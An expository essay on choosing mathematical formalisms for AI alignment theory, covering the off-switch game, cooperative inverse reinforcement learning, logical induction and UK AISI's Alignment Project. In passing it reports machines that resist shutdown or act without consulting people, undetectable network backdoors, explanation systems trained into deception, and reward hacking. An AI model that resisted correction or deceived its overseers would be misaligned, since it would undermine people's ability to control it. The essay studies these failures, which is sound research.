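# Adapting Existing Formalisms or Inventing New Ones in AI Alignment Theory

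## What a formalism is and how researchers came to disagree about choosing one

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Much of this work is experimental, but a smaller part is theoretical. Theorists want to define exactly what a safe system would be and prove which designs would qualify. To do this they need a formalism, which is a set of mathematical objects and rules for stating problems exactly and proving theorems about them. Theorists disagree about whether to adapt the formalisms that AI research already uses or invent new ones. Those who try to invent new ones think the existing ones cannot state the most important problems.

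### What a formalism does: the off switch

The statement "a robot should let people switch it off" leaves open what the robot can do about its switch, what it knows, what it is trying to achieve and how the person decides whether to press the switch. Until someone settles these points, there is nothing to prove. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues noted that the debate about shutdown had so far relied on informal arguments. Some commentators held that a machine would resist shutdown only if its programmers gave it an instinct for self-preservation. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on, since a machine that is off achieves nothing.

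Their model has one human and one robot. The robot is considering an action $a$, which is worth $U_a$ to the human. The human knows $U_a$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot aims to get as much value for the human as it can. It moves first and can do $a$ at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose $a$ and wait. If it waits, the human either switches it off (worth 0) or lets the action go ahead (worth $U_a$).

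Some invented numbers show how the model yields an answer. Suppose the robot's belief puts probability 0.8 on $U_a = 10$ and 0.2 on $U_a = -20$. Acting at once has an expected value of $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$. A human who knows the true amount will permit the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$. The robot does better to wait. In general, if $\pi(U_a)$ is the probability that the human lets the action proceed, the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is

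$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U_a)\,U_a] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\, 0\}.$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that $\Delta$ is above zero whenever the human chooses rationally and the robot thinks $U_a$ could be either positive or negative.

If the human instead presses the switch at random, permitting the action with probability $p$ regardless of its value, waiting is worth $4p$. This is never more than 4, so the robot has no reason to wait. One line of algebra in the formal version shows that the answer depends on how the person decides, which was not apparent from the English sentence. A critic who doubts the result knows which assumption to attack.

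The choice of objects also limits which questions a formalism can address. This robot has three fixed actions and does its arithmetic instantly, so the game as it stands cannot represent a robot that lacks the time to work out its expected values, or one that might rewrite its own program. The two camps disagree about whether a theorist can add such things to an existing formalism or must start again with different objects.

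### The standard tools

Most alignment theory starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), the usual model of a decision-maker that acts over time. The recent introduction *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an MDP as a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, r, \gamma)$: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$. Reinforcement learning searches for such a policy by trial and error. Often the agent has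 only partial information about the state, as a robot with one camera does, and the model is then a partially observable MDP (POMDP). The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the plain MDP as the special case in which the agent observes the state itself.

In an MDP, somebody supplies the reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers it from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed this problem on the assumption that the behaviour is optimal. They gave three algorithms, two of which need the whole policy, while the third needs only a finite set of recorded trajectories. In every case, many reward functions fit the behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any observation and is uninformative. Ng and Russell proposed heuristics for choosing among the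 candidates, such as preferring a reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

For questions about cause and effect, AI researchers use the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each node is a variable and each arrow a direct causal influence, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it began. If $pa_i$ stands for the parents of variable $x_i$ (the nodes with arrows into it), the probability of a complete state of affairs is a product of local terms:

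$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid pa_i).$$

One represents an intervention on a variable by deleting the arrows into it, fixing its value and leaving the rest of the graph unchanged. For instance, low air pressure makes a barometer needle fall and also brings storms, so a person who sees the needle fall should expect a storm. Pushing the needle down with a finger gives no reason to expect one, because the push cuts the arrow from pressure to needle.

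Bayesian updating is the standard account of learning from evidence. The learner begins with a prior probability for each hypothesis $h$ and revises it on seeing evidence $e$ by Bayes' rule, $P(h \mid e) = P(e \mid h)P(h)/P(e)$. Many of the theorems about it rely on realizability, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* as the assumption that the prior gives at least some probability to the true environment. Even without realizability, a learner that gives a hypothesis a prior of 1/1024 will never fall more than 10 bits behind that hypothesis in total predictive score, however much data it sees. But other guarantees can fail. For example, if a coin is fair but a learner considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 25% of the time or 75% of the time, each toss multiplies or divides the odds between them by three, and the learner keeps swinging from near-certainty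 in one false hypothesis to near-certainty in the other for as long as the tossing continues. Demski and Garrabrant list further failures, including badly calibrated probabilities and mistaken causal structure.

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, combines Bayesian updating with reinforcement learning and removes every limit on computing power. At step $k$ it chooses the action

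$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} (r_k + \cdots + r_m) \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer, and $q$ is a program that might be the environment. The last sum runs over every program that would output exactly the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ when given the actions $a$. A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. This preference for short programs comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, published in 1964. The rest of the formula alternates between averaging over what the environment may return and choosing the best action, up to a final step $m$.

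AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can run it, but it serves as an ideal. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as an intended "formal gold standard" for general intelligence. They also call it a Cartesian dualist because it interacts with the world from outside, like a person playing a video game. This makes realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among those the agent considers, fragile. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the assumption fails if the environment contains a second AIXI, so theorems that depend on it do not apply. An embedded agent, which is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world, is always in a similar position.

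### Four degrees of novelty

A theorist with an alignment problem can use one of these tools unchanged, and *The Off-Switch Game* nearly does. Its payoffs, prior beliefs and expected utilities are ordinary game theory, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken their main theorem to an old result that free information never has negative expected value for a rational decision-maker.

Extending a formalism means keeping its core and adding parts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a second paper by the same four researchers, extends the multi-player version of the MDP by making the reward depend on a parameter only the human can see. The result is an assistance game, in which a machine serves a person whose preferences it does not know at the start. In this debate, adapting a formalism covers both using it unchanged and extending it.

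Borrowing a formalism brings in mathematics already developed outside mainstream AI. In an early example from 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied the prisoner's dilemma using provability logic, a part of mathematical logic that deals with what formal systems can prove about their own proofs. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both would gain from mutual cooperation. The players in the versions they studied are programs that read each other's source code and act on what they can prove about it. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) report in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that some of these programs cooperate robustly in a single round and still cannot be exploited. Later researchers have borrowed from complexity theory and statistical physics.

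Inventing a formalism means defining new basic objects. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defined a new criterion for reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A logical inductor is a reasoner that meets this criterion.

These differ by degree, with no sharp boundaries between them. The criterion from Garrabrant and colleagues is the standard example of invention, yet they present it as a weakened form of a much older one. The older criterion is that nobody should be able to assemble a "Dutch book" against a reasoner, meaning a set of bets on which the reasoner is sure to lose. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used it to defend ordinary probability theory in works published in 1931 and 1937.

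Reflective oracles are harder to classify as adaptation or invention. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, designed one that answers questions about machines equipped with the same oracle, and that randomizes wherever a definite answer would produce a paradox. They used it to build a version of AIXI that does fall within its own class of hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. The oracle is new, but the formalism around it is Hutter's, even though MIRI is the institute people most associate with starting afresh.

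It may help to look at how much existing theory still applies after researchers change a formalism. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies in their game reduces to solving a POMDP, so general POMDP algorithms carry over, though the reduced problem can still be very hard. No such algorithms carried over to the logical inductor, and its inventors had to prove its properties one by one, in an appendix of about fifty pages.

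### The 2014 agenda and the two papers of 2016

The disagreement has a fairly clear starting document. MIRI's blog post *Our new technical research agenda overview* (23 December 2014) announced a report by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, which later became *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems that could be worked on immediately, that few people were studying, that bore on alignment in particular, and that nobody could safely hand over to AI systems. They left out program verification, for example, although they thought it important, because an active community was already working on it.

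What remained was fourteen technical problems under six topics. For each topic Soares and Fallenstein explained where the available theories or proposals stopped short.

| Topic | Named problems | Where existing ideas stop short, according to the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | Naturalized induction (learning about a world that contains the learner); ontology identification (finding the things a goal refers to inside a world-model) | Solomonoff's theory and AIXI keep agent and environment apart |
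| Decision theory | Theory of counterfactuals (what would happen if the agent acted otherwise); logical counterfactuals (what this would imply for other programs) | Pearl's causal reasoning neglects the fact that two copies of one program must act alike |
| Logical uncertainty | Impossible possibilities (reasoning about cases that logic may rule out); logical priors (starting probabilities for mathematical statements) | Probability theory assumes a reasoner who knows every consequence of each hypothesis |
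| Vingean reflection | Vingean reflection (reasoning about agents smarter than oneself); the Löbian obstacle (trusting a reasoner similar to oneself without paradox) | Backward induction needs a forecast of each move the smarter agent would make |
| Error tolerance | Corrigibility (accepting correction); utility indifference (switching goals on demand); domesticity (having little impact) | Penalties for deception leave the agent a motive to evade the definition of deception |
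| Value specification | Multi-level world-models (built from sense data); ambiguity identification (spotting what training data leave open); operator modeling (extracting a person's preferences from a model of that person) | Inverse reinforcement learning is a good start but leaves many questions open |

A fifteenth problem, which they classed as philosophical, was what an agent ought to do when it is uncertain what it ought to do.

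In their agenda, Soares and Fallenstein saw value in existing mathematics. They praised Solomonoff's answers as insightful and asked for their counterpart for an embedded agent. They wrote that people might yet develop or extend game theory, probability theory and Bayesian networks as tools, provided that someone first worked out how to reason under logical uncertainty. They complained that nobody could yet state certain problems precisely, and they wanted that done before anyone built a machine smarter than its makers.

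Prominent examples of both strategies appeared within about three months of each other in 2016. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, came out in June. Russell had written the 2000 IRL paper with Andrew Ng. *Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor at MIRI, followed in September. Soares had co-written the 2014 agenda. The two papers address different problems. In the agenda's terms, the Berkeley paper belongs under value specification and the MIRI paper under logical uncertainty, so the success of one would not show that the mathematics in the other was a bad choice.

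## The case for building on known mathematics

Researchers who adapt an existing formalism usually begin by arguing that it can already express the ideas they need. In 2023 Everitt, Hammond and colleagues made this argument for causality on behalf of the Causal Incentives Working Group, which studies AI agents with causal models. They pointed out that many of the words people use to describe safe and unsafe machines are causal. A system is goal-directed if its goals cause its behaviour. Intentions are reasons for acting, and reasons are causes. Manipulating or deceiving someone means influencing what they do or believe, usually on purpose.

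The choice of mathematics affects which failures researchers can tell apart. Suppose two cleaning robots both report a dirty floor as clean. One has a broken sensor, and the other earns a reward whenever its owner believes the floor is clean. If their past reports are identical, statistics about those reports cannot distinguish the robots. A causal model can, because it also describes what would happen if someone changed the setup. If the owner's belief stopped affecting the reward, the second robot would have no reason to misreport, while the first would keep misreporting.

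Everitt and colleagues hope for a theory of agency that would explain what kinds of agent can exist, how to recognise one and how humans might lose control over their own lives. MIRI's researchers ask some of the same questions. The working group lists agent foundations, the search for a mathematical account of agents, among the research that its own work should complement.

Stuart Russell's choice of inverse reinforcement learning rests on a similar claim. Ng and Russell noted in 2000 that reinforcement learning presupposes the reward function to be the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task. For example, if a road closes, a driver can no longer follow a memorised list of turns but can still choose a route by preferring short journeys. This is a reason for a machine that must serve people in unfamiliar situations to learn what they value as well as what they do, and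 inverse reinforcement learning was an existing method for learning people's values.

Each of these arguments supports one particular formalism. People who favor known mathematics also make four general arguments for it: its theorems carry over to the new problem, reviewers can judge the work, people already trained in it can start at once, and engineers can apply the results to systems they already describe in the same terms.

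### Known results carry over

Once a theorist has restated a problem in a known formalism, every theorem about that formalism applies to the problem too. Reducing the assistance game to a POMDP worked this way. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government research body, suggests further examples in the agenda for its Alignment Project, a grant programme launched in 2025. One concerns interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, where researchers may come to understand a network's overall plan of computation while some of its parts stay opaque. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI proposes modelling such a network as a small circuit that calls on functions nobody has analysed. Theorists already have techniques for models of this kind from studying privacy and statistical fairness.

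Theorists can also learn from known results which goals to give up. Bayesian updating is easy to write down, but it takes exponential time in general over a network of many linked variables. Fifty yes-or-no variables have more than a quadrillion combinations of values, and each extra variable doubles the number. UK AISI therefore expects that guarantees for AI systems that use Bayesian reasoning will have to be based on something weaker than the exact answer. One candidate is an output that a limited set of tests could not distinguish from the correct probabilities. A theorist who started from new definitions might take years to discover this kind of computational barrier.

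However, a theorem borrowed from another field holds only under its original assumptions. Backdoors, for example, are hidden modifications that make a network misbehave when it receives a particular trigger. Cryptographers have shown how to insert backdoors that nobody can detect, assuming a standard cryptographic problem is as hard as they believe. As UK AISI's *Research Areas in Information Theory and Cryptography* points out, this construction needs a network with special algebraic structure, and whether a more general method exists is an open question. The result still rules out a detector that works on every network, but it leaves open whether one could work on the networks that companies train.

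Guarantees are more fragile than impossibility results. UK AISI concedes that its theorems about one form of debate between AI systems assume everyone knows which steps of an argument are shaky, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. The models in which theorists can prove things are mostly special cases. A guarantee proved for a special case leaves every other case open, but an impossibility proof still rules out any guarantee meant to cover that case. Researchers who adapt existing mathematics can therefore rely more on the impossibility results they inherit than on the guarantees.

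### Reviewers can judge the work

A reviewer who already knows the definitions can concentrate on how the theorist uses them. She can try the standard counterexamples, and she will notice when a theorem is an old one under a new name. For instance, a game theorist reading *The Off-Switch Game* already knows the result about free information that its main theorem resembles.

Software can now do part of the checking. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist until 2026, appealed for help on a forum for users of Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step. His post, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025), listed formalising mathematical safety results as one of two ways Lean users could contribute. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that AI systems may be able to automate theory sooner than experiments, because a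 proof gives them a clear signal of success.

This supports using mathematics instead of informal argument, but it gives little reason to prefer old mathematics to new. Lean can in principle check the proofs in *Logical Induction* as strictly as it checks a theorem about POMDPs. If known formalisms have an advantage here, it must come from their definitions. People have used the old definitions for decades and found out which variants fail. A reader has to judge a new definition by its inventor's explanation and the theorems that follow from it.

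A good definition may still have little to do with alignment, and a specialist in complexity theory or economics may not be able to tell whether it does. UK AISI faced this problem when it chose which research to fund. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026), assessors scored every submission for relevance, feasibility and the team's ability. Shortlisted applicants then worked with the institute on their theory of change, an account of how the research would make AI safer. Expert reviewers assessed the full proposals in depth only after that. Familiar mathematics had made the proposals easier to judge as mathematics, but someone still had to check whether they addressed the right problem.

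### Trained people can start at once

The fullest statement of the argument from collaborators is in Critch and Krueger's (2020) survey, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which examines how each of twenty-nine contemporary research directions could help prevent AI from causing human extinction. Andrew Critch had co-invented logical induction four years earlier, so he had worked on both sides of this dispute. David Krueger was at Mila, a machine learning institute in Montreal.

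Critch and Krueger noticed that most research relevant to extinction is also relevant to smaller problems of safety and ethics, and that researchers therefore tend to explain it in terms of the smaller problems. They called this "a feature, not a bug", because the overlap could lead to collaborations. For each research direction, they described a scenario in which it would reduce the risk of extinction. Under the heading "Actionability", they listed existing work that a newcomer could build on.

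Calibration is a typical research direction. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so about 90% of the statements it rates as 90% likely turn out to be true. Engineers already want this from ordinary question-answering software. Critch and Krueger suggested that a powerful system could also use calibrated confidence to shut down or act cautiously when it is unsure that its decisions are what people want. A statistician who works on calibration could contribute to this work without learning any new mathematics.

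The survey also groups its research directions by how many people and AI systems are involved, and by whether the aim is for people to understand, instruct or control the systems. This grouping shows a danger in recruiting researchers to work on whatever they already do well. Suppose they learn how one person can safely delegate work to one system. Companies will then release many such systems to many people, and the researchers' success could cause harm if nobody has studied how all these people and systems interact. Critch and Krueger therefore wanted research on many people and many systems to keep pace with research on one of each.

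They also conceded that researchers would probably pursue many of the twenty-nine directions anyway, for reasons unrelated to extinction, which weakens the argument somewhat. If a specialist would have done the same work without being recruited, the field gains little beyond a label. It gains more only when someone changes the question, such as from calibrated answers to calibrated decisions about shutting down.

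### The Alignment Project

UK AISI has made the largest recent bet on this view, with a research agenda organised by academic discipline. Its *Our priority research areas* advises readers to go straight to their own field and lists the fields roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. The questions for complexity theorists concern when a weak supervisor can reliably oversee a stronger AI system. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks how the training process shapes a network's behaviour in situations not covered in training. Other pages pose questions for game theorists and cryptographers, and at the empirical end *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for tests that turn alignment's conceptual difficulties into measurable tasks. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, which introduces the collection, explains that UK AISI deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community "currently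 underrates".

Irving told the Lean users that a core theme was to increase the number of theorists and verification experts working on safety, "including people who have not worked in the space before". He gave his reasons in an October 2025 keynote, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. People had so far spent only a few thousand person-years on alignment, mostly on a handful of approaches. In theoretical computer science, single ideas have made hopeless problems manageable. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secrets, grew from the observation that some operations are easy to perform and hard to reverse. Because people have approached alignment from few angles, similar ideas may still be within reach.

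The first funding round ran from 30 July to 10 September 2025, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. In February 2026, UK AISI reported that it had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then, total funding had risen from £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

Some of the winners are established academics in other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will apply mechanism design, the study of how rules shape the behaviour of self-interested parties. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, Benjamin Van Roy at Stanford will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, and a Stanford team led by the statistician John Duchi will study what data a system needs to reflect people's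 honest preferences.

These numbers show that trained people are willing to join the field, but UK AISI awarded the grants only in February 2026, so it is too early to know what they will find. "At once" is also an exaggeration, because applicants needed help connecting their expertise to the problem. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* offers grant holders an alignment expert to discuss ideas with throughout their work. The host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution remarked in *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* that fields such as complexity theory and game theory are only beginning to take AI seriously.

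Further rounds of grants are in doubt. Ministers announced the grants in February 2026, in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and promised a second round that summer. By August UK AISI had closed applications and said it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. Irving has also left UK AISI for a new organisation, Resolution. He told 80,000 Hours that the alignment team's work at UK AISI was a bet on building up the field, and that Resolution would rely more heavily on machines. He thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two to three years, which leaves little time for newcomers to settle in. If AI systems can soon do a trained theorist's work, the argument from collaborators weakens, but the argument from checking strengthens because people will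 have many more proofs to verify.

### Engineers can use the results

The last argument is that results in known mathematics are easier to apply. Engineers already describe their systems in terms of policies, rewards and probability distributions, so they can try out a result in those terms without first translating it. For example, with a grant from the Alignment Project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network during training. Any engineer who trains networks could swap one optimiser for another. With today's optimisers, engineers find it hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. The new one, Energy Conserving Descent, follows a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome easier to predict and influence. According to UK AISI, the researchers will test the method at a meaningful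 scale and see whether it can steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions.

So far, a shared vocabulary has not been enough to get theory used. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the large AI companies do hardly any theory. He attributed this to habit, since their researchers have learned from decades of machine learning that experiments work.

A more serious difficulty is that techniques that work on present systems may fail on more capable ones. Critch and Krueger warned that such techniques could create a false sense of security. Their example was switching off a machine that malfunctions. This works for many simple machines, but it fails if society has come to depend on the system for something like food distribution, or if the system can act to prevent the shutdown. They also saw a danger in software that explains a network's decisions in ordinary language. One such system produced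 plausible explanations that did not always match how the network had reached its decision. If engineers improve the explanations by rewarding whatever convinces people, they are in effect training the system to deceive whenever it has made a mistake. Measured scores on present systems might still rise during this training.

Irving's experience at DeepMind supports the same point. Around 2022, his team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist. When they then trained it to write poetry as well, he told 80,000 Hours, it would readily write racist poems. He expects the move to superhuman systems to be a larger change than the move from questions to poems, and he wants theory partly because nobody can run experiments on systems that do not exist yet. If he is right, a theory's fit with present engineering matters less. He also hopes for theories that ignore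 the details of the network altogether, as an account of steel beams can ignore atoms. Such a theory might apply widely even if its terms were unfamiliar to engineers.

### The objection that tools select problems

Critics of adaptation object that a theorist with a familiar tool will work on the problems it can express and neglect the others. Someone who kept refining the off-switch game, for example, could write many sound, publishable papers about uncertain payoffs without learning anything about robots that rewrite their own programs. The advantages of known mathematics could make this neglect worse, because reviewers, collaborators and engineers find it easiest to reward work in terms they already know.

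UK AISI accepts part of this criticism. Its alignment team writes in the institute's research agenda that researchers cannot easily tell which problems matter most, so they drift towards ones that are "theoretically appealing or empirically tractable". The Alignment Project has the same problem to a mild degree. Some fields in its agenda have far longer lists of questions than others. UK AISI says this largely reflects its staff and collaborators' earlier work, and asks readers not to treat the length of a list as a sign of importance.

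Adapters reply that a theorist can choose the problem before choosing the tool. Critch and Krueger did this when they defined the danger without reference to any formalism. They call an AI system "prepotent" if its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of people could stop the change. A system that copied itself very fast, like a virus, could qualify without being a rational agent or especially intelligent. They then looked for research that might help, sampling from conceptually different areas of AI to avoid overlooking something.

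UK AISI's alignment team proposes to start from safety case sketches. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Researchers begin with the claim that the system is safe and break it into smaller claims until each is small enough to test or prove. They can then see which parts of the argument lack support, including parts that don't suit anyone's favourite methods. In his keynote, Irving adds that researchers should then write each problem in the languages of the relevant disciplines and state what each formal version captures and misses. He defends drastic simplifications, such as physicists' spherical cows, as long as everyone knows they are unrealistic and someone later checks the results against reality.

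These are good answers to neglect. If complexity theorists ignore self-modification, the gap will appear in a written list of omissions, and someone from another field may take it up. They help less if no existing field can state the problem. The safety case sketch will then contain a claim such as "the system does not intend to deceive us", which everyone agrees is important but nobody can define exactly. Everitt and colleagues believe that causal models can already make such claims precise, so they see a smaller gap than critics do. Irving is less sure. When 80,000 Hours asked him for alignment's counterpart to the atom or the Nash equilibrium, he said the field has concepts, such as reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task), but they all have holes. He thought better definitions might be fairly easy to find because so few people had looked for them.

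UK AISI hopes for such definitions as well. Its page on complexity theory compares them to entropy, the quantity that Claude Shannon put at the centre of information theory in 1948. If a source produces symbol $i$ with probability $p_i$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47. Shannon proved that no code can record a long run of tosses in fewer bits per toss than the coin's entropy, on average, without losing information. UK AISI suspects that formalising some intuitive concepts in AI security would similarly make intractable problems approachable.

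Both camps can cite this precedent. Shannon defined entropy with ordinary probabilities and logarithms, so it needed no new foundations, but he still had to define it, because applying earlier theorems about communication would not have produced it. UK AISI is also open to a more radical break. At the end of the same page, under "Moonshots", it asks for new paradigms and recommends work by Appel and Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision that replaces single probability distributions with sets of them.

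## Assistance games: inverse reinforcement learning extended to a machine that serves a person

Inverse reinforcement learning could be used to build a helpful machine that watches a person, works out what reward she is pursuing, and then pursues it too. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in this plan. A robot that copies the reward of someone who makes coffee every morning will try to get coffee for itself rather than for her. The method also assumes that she acts as if nobody were watching and does each task as efficiently as possible, but people who are teaching explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is and let the learner make a bad first cup.

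The first fault is easy to repair by giving the robot the objective "maximize reward for the human" and letting it learn what that reward is. Repairing the second requires a model in which the person can respond to the robot, and so a two-player game. The researchers called this assistance game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

### From one learner to two players

A CIRL game is a tuple

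$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle.$$

The states $\mathcal{S}$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ come unchanged from the Markov decision process. The human and the robot each have their own set of actions, $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$, and the transition probabilities $T$ depend on both actions. $\Theta$ is a set of possible preferences. The reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ depends on the state, both actions and the human's actual preferences $\theta$. $P_0$ is a probability distribution over starting states and preferences.

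The game starts with a randomly chosen state and value of $\theta$. The human sees $\theta$, while the robot knows only the probability of each value. At every step both players see the state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and observe each other's action. Because they share the reward, both benefit when the human teaches and the robot learns, although nobody has programmed these behaviors.

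Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is a special case. If the human acts as though she were alone, the robot's best response is to run it and then maximize the average of the rewards it still considers possible. But acting as though she were alone is often a mistake, as an example from the paper shows. A person needs paperclips, worth $\theta$ each, and staples, worth $1-\theta$ each. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so she slightly prefers staples. Alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between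 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55).

A robot that ignores this kind of teaching can also learn less than it should. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what it can infer. Suppose the person's action is the only best one for goal A, but one of two equally good actions for goal B. A robot that starts with even odds on the two goals and assumes she is acting alone can raise its belief in A only to 2/3, even if it takes her to be perfectly rational. It can become more confident only if she chooses her action for what it reveals and the robot expects her to.

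Games in which several players hold private information are usually far too hard to solve, because the computation that general algorithms need grows doubly exponentially. In CIRL only $\theta$ is private, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could imagine a coordinator who sees everything both players see and gives each a rule to follow. The coordinator doesn't know $\theta$, and therefore faces a POMDP with $|\mathcal{S}| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states, or 2,000 if there are 100 states and 20 possible goals. As a result, the robot can discard the history of the game and keep only the current state and its current belief about $\theta$.

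Part of the difficulty remains, because the coordinator's rule for the human must name an action for every possible goal. With five actions and 20 goals, there are about 95 trillion such rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. Its method also allows for a human who isn't perfectly rational. Neither result shows how a real person and a real robot could settle on matching policies without a coordinator, which the 2016 paper left as future work.

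### When a robot should leave its switch alone

The off-switch game is a small assistance game in which a machine can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to decide. Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth $6 - 4 = 2$ on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ if the human never makes a mistake.

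Now let her make the wrong choice with probability $p$. She permits a good action with probability $1-p$ and a bad one with probability $p$, so waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 10(1-p) - 0.4 \times 10p = 6 - 10p.$$

Waiting beats acting only if $p$ is below 0.4. If the robot is instead 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth $9.5 - 10p$, so the limit falls to 0.05. With these symmetric payoffs, a robot that favours the action defers only when the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

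Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a milder model of human error, in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The human lets the action proceed with probability $1/(1+e^{-U_a/\beta})$, where $U_a$ is its value to her and a larger $\beta$ means she is less rational. With $\beta = 5$, she errs about 12% of the time when the action is worth 10 or −10, and about 45% of the time when it is worth 1 or −1. With this person, the robot in the example would wait if it were 60% sure the action was good and go ahead if it were 95% sure.

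A robot is sometimes right to go ahead without deferring to a person. For example, the researchers argue that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger an off switch. A designer who wants more deference also cannot simply make the robot very unsure. In the researchers' simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered that value, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

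Later work has generalized the result without overturning it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any belief and any pattern of human error, and proves that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model the human as sending costly messages about her preferences and consider several kinds of limited rationality. They again find that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

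The result also requires that asking carry no penalty, a point that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits to Freedman and Gleave. The robot that is 95% sure gains only 0.5 by consulting a human who makes no mistakes. If the penalty for the delay is larger than that, the robot will act without asking.

### A robot with the wrong reward function

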